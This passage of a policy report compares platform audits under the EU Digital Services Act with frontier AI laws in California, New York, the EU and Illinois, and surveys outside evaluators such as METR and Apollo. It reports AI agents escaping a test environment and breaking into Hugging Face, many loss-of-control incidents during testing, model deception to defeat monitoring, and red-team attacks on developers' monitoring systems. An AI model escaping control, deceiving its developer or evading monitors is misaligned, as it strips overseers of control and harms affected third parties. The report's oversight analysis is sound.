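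A platform that receives recommendations has a month to write an implementation report, in which it must justify rejecting any of them. The audit firm Forvis Mazars pointed out that the draft rules did not specify whether an auditor should check this report. The platform must publish the documents within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission gets the full text.

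A negative opinion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform has 65 duties and an independent 1% chance of failing each, it has a 48% chance of at least one negative opinion (1 − 0.99⁶⁵). The overall opinion therefore barely distinguishes a platform that sends some notices late from one that ignores its main risks.

### Opinions in the first two rounds

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG has also analysed both rounds of audits, in *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) and *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

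| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The percentages for individual duties add up to 100% in each round, so they evidently leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion. In the first round, nine of the 19 platforms had several such duties.

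The average also does not show the large difference between kinds of duty. The next table uses KPMG's figures for 2025 and does count the missing opinions.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce them (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided, and how to appeal (16.5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

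Auditors gave clients negative opinions far more often on the notices, where they could check whether a message went out on time, than on systemic risk. Fear of losing the client cannot fully explain their leniency on systemic risk, since the same firms reported failures elsewhere. But a negative opinion on notices probably does less harm to an auditor's relationship with the client, because the client can fix the problem with better software.

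### YouTube and X

Two first-round audits of compliance with Article 34, EY's of YouTube and FTI Consulting's of X, show how much the result depended on the auditor. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes EY's work as mostly a check of procedure. EY inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasoning YouTube used to score each risk, but gave little sign of questioning the criteria or estimating the risks itself.

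FTI found that X's assessment had not properly analysed how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but never produced the document. FTI also objected that X had listed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a way to reduce risk, when it might also create some. Under that policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X was the only one of the 19 services to receive negative opinions on Articles 34 and 35.

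Part of this standard comes from the Act, which names the algorithm, moderation, advertising and data practices as factors to consider, so an auditor can treat a missing analysis as a breach. The objection to X's speech policy depended on FTI's own judgment, and another competent auditor might have disagreed. Holznagel allows that X may comply less than other platforms, which could explain some of the gap between the two audits.

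Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY could not interpret the law. It instead copied the Act's wording into its report as the "audit criteria" and added Meta's definitions where Meta had them. For decisions on users' complaints, Facebook defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours. It defined users who "frequently" post illegal content as those with seven violations in a year, and blocked them for 24 hours.

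Suppose a platform answers 96% of complaints within 72 hours but only half within 24. An auditor who accepts the platform's 72-hour benchmark can measure perfectly and issue a favourable opinion, while one who thinks the law requires an answer within a day would find that the platform fails half the time. Testing more complaints would not settle the disagreement. An auditor who never questions the client's benchmarks will not detect one that is too lenient.

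### Duties the auditors would not judge

Auditors most often withheld an opinion because the Commission was already investigating the platform. EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties for this reason, including the main ones on systemic risk and the protection of minors. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors that they should often refrain from judging a duty under investigation, because the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

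Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for auditors to decline to judge duties that the Commission is investigating. Auditors have a right to all relevant data, and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. A regulator might always know something an auditor does not, so accepting that as a reason would excuse auditors from judging almost anything. Declining also removes the outside check from the duties where problems are most likely. FTI did judge X's compliance with duties under investigation, and stated that its report did not prejudge the Commission's case.

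X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO for the second round. BDO's report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), gives no opinion on ten duties that the Commission was investigating, including both duties on which FTI had given a negative opinion. For 14 others, nothing relevant had happened during the year, so BDO assessed only the design of X's processes. Its remaining opinions were all positive or positive with comments.

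BDO still called its overall opinion "Negative" because of the ten missing opinions. Under the rule it quotes, that word applies only when the auditor gives a negative opinion on at least one duty, and BDO gave none. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of similar gaps. A reader comparing the overall results would think X had done worse than Facebook, when the two auditors had only labelled missing opinions differently.

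Albert sees X's change of auditor as a way of escaping criticism. X's motive is uncertain, but FTI lost the client after an unfavourable report. The same risk discouraged honest reporting among Gujarat's pollution auditors. Yet most platforms with negative opinions kept their auditors. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, changed firms.

### Opinions beside the Commission's findings

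The Dutch regulator ACM confirms that the Commission had imposed three fines under the Act by July 2026. In the cases below, the public audits mostly contain nothing that can be compared with the Commission's findings.

| Subject | Auditor | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X's advertising archive and verification badges | BDO gave no opinion in 2025 | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| X's systemic risks | FTI negative in 2024, BDO no opinion in 2025 | Still investigating in December 2025 |
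| AliExpress's risks from illegal products | KPMG gave no opinion in 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| Temu's risks from illegal products | Temu had published no audit by December 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 |

The AliExpress decision shows that an outsider can judge the substance of a risk assessment. Ernicke's *Digital Services Act* reports that the company underestimated the amount of illegal goods on its site by relying on a single metric that covered only part of its moderation. The Commission's preliminary findings, reported in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*, add that AliExpress ignored how few resources it gave to moderation, did not properly enforce its penalties against repeat offenders, and had detection systems that dishonest traders could manipulate.

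An auditor with access to AliExpress's staff and data could have found most of this by asking what the metric left out, without settling what the Act means by an acceptable risk. But the auditors had much less time than the Commission, which spent more than two years on this case, while FTI spent about five months on all of X's duties. AliExpress calls the fine disproportionate and says it does not reflect the company's improvements (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*).

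In Pornhub's case, the auditor and EU officials agree. Officials have called on the site to verify the age of all visitors. Pornhub refuses, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the auditor, FTI, rejected this argument and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub has not changed its policy in response to either negative opinion.

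Officials have also at times assessed platforms' handling of systemic risk generously. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* describes an official study that listed serious risks but concluded that the platforms' countermeasures were generally effective. The study drew partly on the platforms' own reports, so it gives the auditors' favourable opinions little independent support.

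### Algorithms, redactions and benchmarks

Under the Act, auditors should be able to examine algorithms. Yet EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithmic systems. EY's explanation was that algorithms may be biased or may not work as intended, but Holznagel considers that a reason to test them. The Commission's rules are partly to blame, because they require such tests only when other evidence leaves the auditor with "reasonable doubts".

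A team of ten, including a machine-learning specialist, carried out FTI's bolder audit, according to X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). But FTI acknowledged that it had no single quality management system, and it defined reasonable assurance loosely, as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee". BDO followed the accounting profession's standards for assurance and quality control, but told readers less about X's systemic risks. The best team would presumably combine FTI's willingness to make judgments with BDO's adherence to professional standards.

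Holznagel also wanted auditors to test the platforms themselves, for example by submitting many reports of illegal content and recording what happened. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) considers sampling and legal analysis of content as audit methods. Either approach would measure results directly, as the repeated pollution readings did in Gujarat. In its published account of one test at Facebook, EY says it inspected "a submission" and confirmed that the sender got a receipt. A reader cannot tell whether EY tried different devices, languages or types of account.

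Vague descriptions like this one limit readers more than redaction does. FTI's public report on X hides the names of the audit team, which matters little to readers. It also leaves out the documents proving the team's expertise, which would have helped outsiders judge the auditor. FTI left them out because it did not want them to circulate freely, and anyone who wants them has to ask FTI.

On benchmarks, the auditors can reply that writing the law is not their job. BDO's report leaves interpretation to X. KPMG complained after the first round that many benchmarks were ambiguous or hard to audit, and has since called for more guidance on Articles 34 and 35. Holznagel answers that an auditor who adopts the client's reading checks compliance with the client's version of the law. He accepts that auditors who interpreted the Act themselves would disagree with one another, as lower courts do, and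 expects the disagreement to help settle what the Act requires. That could work if the Commission or a court eventually chose between the readings, but until then platforms could choose the auditor whose reading suited them best.

Better benchmarks might not be numerical. In *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, the German think tank SNV criticized metrics for the probability and severity of risks. It preferred standard risk scenarios, which would let readers compare platforms, and wanted auditors to consult civil society groups and other outside experts.

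When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally responded to the practice of withholding opinions. It has added a different check at AliExpress, where a monitoring trustee reports to it on whether the company keeps a set of binding commitments. These commitments are specific, which makes them easier to check than a duty to reduce systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding* says the trustee will report on a fixed schedule and whenever it sees an anomaly.

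### From 2024 to 2026

The fall in negative opinions between the first two rounds, from 11% to 6%, probably reflects some real improvement. KPMG found that most platforms had set up general risk frameworks by 2025, and that negative opinions on recommendation systems had disappeared. But the services and auditors also changed between rounds. Four services published their first reports, including Stripchat, a pornography site that received the only fully positive result, and X replaced its most critical auditor. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service, about 23%. That figure may be distorted, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the Act and KPMG counted it for every duty in that article.

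The third round of audit reports began to appear in late November 2026, but some were still missing on 1 December, so it is too early to compare the opinions. The main change so far is in the standard for protecting children. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines advising platforms, for instance, not to rely on a user's stated age alone and to verify age for high-risk content. The guidelines are not binding, but Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own practices with them. Meta says it has "fully integrated" them, and an auditor can test that claim against the Commission's text, which Meta did not write.

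Auditors have no comparable text for most other systemic risks, although Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the third round also covers a code of conduct on disinformation for the platforms that signed it. Scott and Jahangir report that generative AI now appears throughout the companies' assessments, and that Google has added risks such as unhealthy relationships with chatbots. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so OpenAI will have to hire an auditor under the same rules.

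## What frontier AI laws require

Europe's platform auditors struggle because nobody has defined how much systemic risk is too much. Legislators have mostly avoided that question for frontier AI by requiring developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. California and the EU already enforce such laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Only Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028.

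### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

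Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Members of the public can also report incidents, the law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties (California Governor's Office, 2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

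New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with the state and help pay for its oversight. Lawyers' summaries of the Act's thresholds conflict. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lists a $100 million minimum for computing costs and a 100-person threshold for catastrophe, both from the bill legislators passed in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the amended Act shares a template with the California and Illinois laws, so the older figures probably no longer apply.

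Neither California nor New York requires an audit, according to the law firm Cooley. In California, a large developer must state how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it may lawfully report that they took no part. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. These laws still matter because California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, whereas a company could once abandon a voluntary safety promise without legal penalty.

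### The first year of SB 53

Enforcing rules that a company wrote for itself can be difficult. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require for models with strong hacking abilities. In reply, OpenAI interpreted its own rule as applying only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

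A more serious case followed in July, when experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says about 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days. It also says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

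OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has since published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet tested the allegations. If they are true, the public had heard about at most a third of the incidents.

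OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report most of them. Under the law, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The intruders at Hugging Face reached five customer datasets, but no injuries have been reported. A model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgment first, just as listed companies first decide whether a cyberattack is material.

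Reports to the emergency services office are confidential, and the office's first anonymised summary is due in January 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer reported an incident, decided that it did not qualify, or never noticed it. The suit relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Developers choose their own practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. The report also says California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents. The government would rely on both to check developers' claims. The July intrusion came to light because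 OpenAI announced it, and the larger count emerged after investigators asked.

### The EU's outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

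The Act lets providers do the testing themselves, but signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model as well. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary and gives providers one way to show compliance. Most leading Western developers signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate security. The signatory must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission.

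A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model whose risks have already been found acceptable. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on the relevant capability tests and have no other feature likely to raise the risk. This exemption sensibly saves effort on minor releases, and a company's most capable new model should rarely qualify for it.

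The other exception is for a signatory that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must search early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Without such an exception, a shortage of evaluators could block every release. But a developer that offers low fees, little time and strict terms is more likely to find nobody and so qualify for the exception. The Pentagon's planned waivers for a shortage of assessors carried a similar risk.

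The signatory still chooses the evaluator, and nobody accredits or inspects evaluators. But the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. If it sometimes repeated an outside evaluator's tests, the EU would have a backcheck like the one in Gujarat.

### Who needs an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue. The operation count includes later training, so a model initially trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the compute threshold if it receives another 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. A well-funded laboratory with a very powerful model does not need an audit if its revenue is below the threshold.

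From January 2027, large developers must register with Illinois's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of them. New York City had no such list for its bias audits. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Registered developers will also pay for the agency's work, a source of money that the city's regulator lacked.

The main duties in section 10 begin on 1 January 2028. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from its own internal use. The developer sets its own danger thresholds. It must describe its approach to using third parties, but the Act does not require outsiders to test any model.

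From the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, the developer must hire an independent auditor every year. There is no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer that hired its auditor in December 2028 might not publish the first report until well into 2029.

### The auditor and the standard

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, which seems reasonable given how few organisations have expertise in both auditing and frontier model safety. But no official approves the auditor, and the Act creates no licence or examination.

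Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. These rules stop the crudest forms of influence, but a developer can still replace an auditor who reports a problem, which is the pressure that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. The Act does not limit how many years an auditor may stay or specify whether selling the developer other services counts as a financial interest.

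Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are a detailed body of rules for auditing financial statements. No comparable rules exist for auditing a frontier developer, so the first auditors will have to adapt general assurance standards or write their own methods. The Act does not specify whether audits must provide reasonable or limited assurance, so the developer and its auditor can presumably choose in their contract.

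The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 and describe any material deviations. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test every new model for bioweapons assistance before staff use it, but tests only 19 of 20. That is 95% compliance, but the untested model could be the most capable one. An Illinois auditor has more discretion than a financial auditor who finds a material weakness, and could call the developer substantially compliant and mention the missing test later in the report.

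Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The clause covers materials but does not explicitly include running tests on a model. For security, the developer may make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable when a document describes how to steal or misuse a model. But an auditor who cannot keep notes cannot build the kind of file that American inspectors read when they check a financial audit, so a later reviewer would have little to examine.

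### What the public and the state will see

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The report must name the audit staff, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain the method and carry the lead auditor's signature. X's public report in Europe and several of New York's bias audits lacked some of this information.

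The developer makes the redactions, and Illinois officials receive the same redacted copy. The law's text gives officials access only "with redactions", even when they ask, though Cooley just says that the developer provides the report to the state. The European Commission, by contrast, gets the full text of platform audits. The Illinois attorney general would presumably need a subpoena or a lawsuit to read the redacted parts. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

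Lawyers are already advising developers to prepare for mandatory audits. Levi and colleagues suggest running a trial audit before the law requires an audit, and Cooley recommends reviewing the role of legal privilege, since findings could become evidence in court. A trial audit that a lawyer commissions could end up as secret as the forensic reports that follow data breaches. The developer could also use it to fix problems before the official audit.

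### What the auditor does not have to check

SB 315 requires an audit of whether a developer follows section 10 and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a developer's framework defines a model as dangerous only if it can complete every step in making a weapon. If a model completes nine of the ten steps and staff record the result correctly, the auditor can find full compliance, even if a person could easily do the tenth. An auditor who catches 90% of broken procedures could therefore miss nearly all dangerous models whose developers followed their procedures.

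The division is not quite complete, because section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who sees internal results that contradict a published claim of low risk has found a violation, though the developer has a defence if it believes the claim reasonably and in good faith.

It is unclear whether the audit covers incident reporting. Law firms describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act, but the text refers to "this Section", and the duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in a different one, section 15. On a literal reading, an auditor must check that the developer follows its own process for identifying and responding to incidents, but need not check whether it reported them to the state. Another clause suggests that legislators meant to include reporting, because it lets developers comply through an equivalent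 federal law only if that law requires audits of incident reporting at least as strict as those "required by this Act". Illinois should settle this before 2028, because comparing internal records with official reports is one of the easiest and most useful checks an auditor could make. In OpenAI's case, that comparison would have covered more than 80 incidents.

An auditor under Illinois law examines the company, possibly without ever testing its model, whereas an evaluator under the EU's Code tests the model but does not check whether the company keeps its promises.

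### Fines

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement and failing to follow the developer's own framework. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is about 80 minutes of sales. If launching a model a week early would bring in an extra $10 million, skipping a week of promised tests would be profitable even if the developer were certain to be fined. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. The attorney general could count several violations separately, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine, but the fine alone is a weak deterrent for the companies the audit covers.

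The penalty for breaking a framework also gives developers a reason to promise less, since each test they commit to is another way to break the law. A developer can weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Critics can compare the published frameworks and complain about the weak ones, which may discourage the better-known companies from promising too little.

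### California's register of auditors

Illinois has created demand for audits without deciding who is qualified to do them, and California has done roughly the reverse. On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that IVOs will be able to assess AI systems and models. Designation is voluntary, and the criteria are due by 2028.

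According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state must set up the register by 1 January 2029, and from then on only auditors on it may conduct a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so a frontier developer can obey both new laws without hiring an auditor.

These laws could still help Illinois, whose developers may treat a California designation as evidence of an auditor's competence. However, the first Illinois audits could begin before California has designated anyone or opened its register. Registration alone would show little about an auditor's honesty or skill, since BF Borgers was also registered. The register's value will depend on whether officials check auditors' work and remove those who do it badly.

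The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both bills because California would set its own audit rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for national requirements. The industry group's objection is reasonable on cost, since a developer could face slightly different audits in several states. But Illinois will need auditors in 2028 whether or not international standards are ready.

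### The Assure Act and Washington

California may soon require AI companies to use outside auditors. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from 7 December, says the bill would station auditors inside the companies and let state officials stop a training run in an emergency. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) adds that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. An auditor who is present all year could notice a skipped test when it happened, and the developer would have less chance to fix problems before an inspection. But working beside the same staff every day can make it harder for the auditor to raise objections.

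Other bills introduced that day would also give outside evaluators a role. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes one that would require continuous oversight by evaluators established under an earlier bill. A second, from Senator Josh Becker, would have independent evaluators verify developers' monthly reports on their use of computing power, though the same outlet's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the cost of those evaluators is still undecided. In November, California had released recommendations for baseline safety standards set by the state (Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*). Auditors could apply such standards in addition to the developer's own framework, but the standards, like the bills, are still proposals.

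The federal government could override much of this. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing officials to challenge state AI laws in court and draft legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its Act seven months later despite the administration's opposition. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed such a bill without an audit requirement, the new law could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

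### The laws side by side

California's two auditor laws place no audit duty on developers, so they appear below only in the row on oversight.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | Providers of models with systemic risk; the Code binds only signatories | Frontier developers from 2027; audits for large ones from 2028 |
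| Who picks and pays the outsider | No outsider required | No outsider required | The provider | The developer |
| Standard | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | The Code's rules for evaluating models | Section 10 and the developer's own framework, under "generally accepted auditing standards" |
| Outsider's access | None required | None required | Adequate access to the model, information and time | Materials "reasonably necessary", with possible limits on notes and copies |
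| Publication | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework and a report on each new model | Full report to the Commission, with public summaries where needed | The same as California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report within 30 days |
| Oversight of outsiders | Register of AI auditors due by 2029, voluntary designation of IVOs | None | No accreditation, but the Commission can run its own evaluations | None |
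| Maximum sanction on the developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

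## Third-party evaluation of frontier models today

Frontier developers already let outsiders test their models, more than a year before the first Illinois audits. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, which it launched in 2023. Developers have usually decided which outsiders to invite, what those outsiders may examine and how long they have. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to bring some evaluators inside their companies to study how staff train and use models, as well as the models themselves.

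### The evaluators and their money

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how much work AI agents can do without human help. It also reviews developers' risk reports and attacks the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. It has grown quickly. In 2025 it was seeking about $5 million for each of its main programmes (METR, 2025), and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the developers that have provided access and free "tokens", the units in which AI companies measure and charge for model use.

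Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and also markets a monitoring product. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company, analyses what happens inside a model as it works, and SecureBio covers biological risks.

Government institutes in the US and Britain test models too. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed both among its outside testers, along with METR, Apollo and a smaller laboratory, Pattern Labs. A publicly funded institute does not depend on the developer's fees, but public funding does not guarantee good tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticized the government tests in April 2026.

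The biggest sums come from a commercial partnership between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. That view fits the record of auditors whose clients pay them.

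The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts several different jobs as third-party evaluation: outsiders may confirm a developer's tests and reasoning ("confirmation"), apply their own methods ("robustness" testing), or lend the developer skills or staff ("supplementation"). Supplementation may make a model safer, but the public learns little from it about whether to believe the developer's claims.

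The teams are small. The table converts several recent projects into person-weeks, assuming that everyone worked full-time unless the source gives another figure.

| Project | People | Time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems, published in March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood Research's attack on OpenAI's monitoring system, published in October 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
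| METR's study of the pace of AI development at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | 2.5 | 11 weeks | 28 |
| Apollo's planned work inside OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | About 100 |

By comparison, the auditors of one larger American company spent 8,000 hours (200 person-weeks) testing its financial controls in 2024, and they worked from a detailed standard.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development and published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. This matters because if models do most of the research, a developer could improve them faster than its staff can check them.

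According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff from 12 August to 29 October and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the scores' growth rate since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

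| Calculation | Recent growth as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR said the lower figure of 1.4 might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

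AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it applies only to well-specified tasks, and much valuable research is not well specified.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

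This is a serious limitation because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. The assessor turns private facts into a public conclusion, which a Redwood Research researcher who posts as Buck calls "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. Financial auditors do the same, since investors never see their files. But government-backed inspectors can read those files, and nobody has a comparable right to read METR's.

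METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and wrote that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was accurate but omitted how close the estimate was to two.

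In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had the right to redact but allowed METR to publish that disagreement.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

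On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to improve their models more slowly. He promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that others could verify such commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day.

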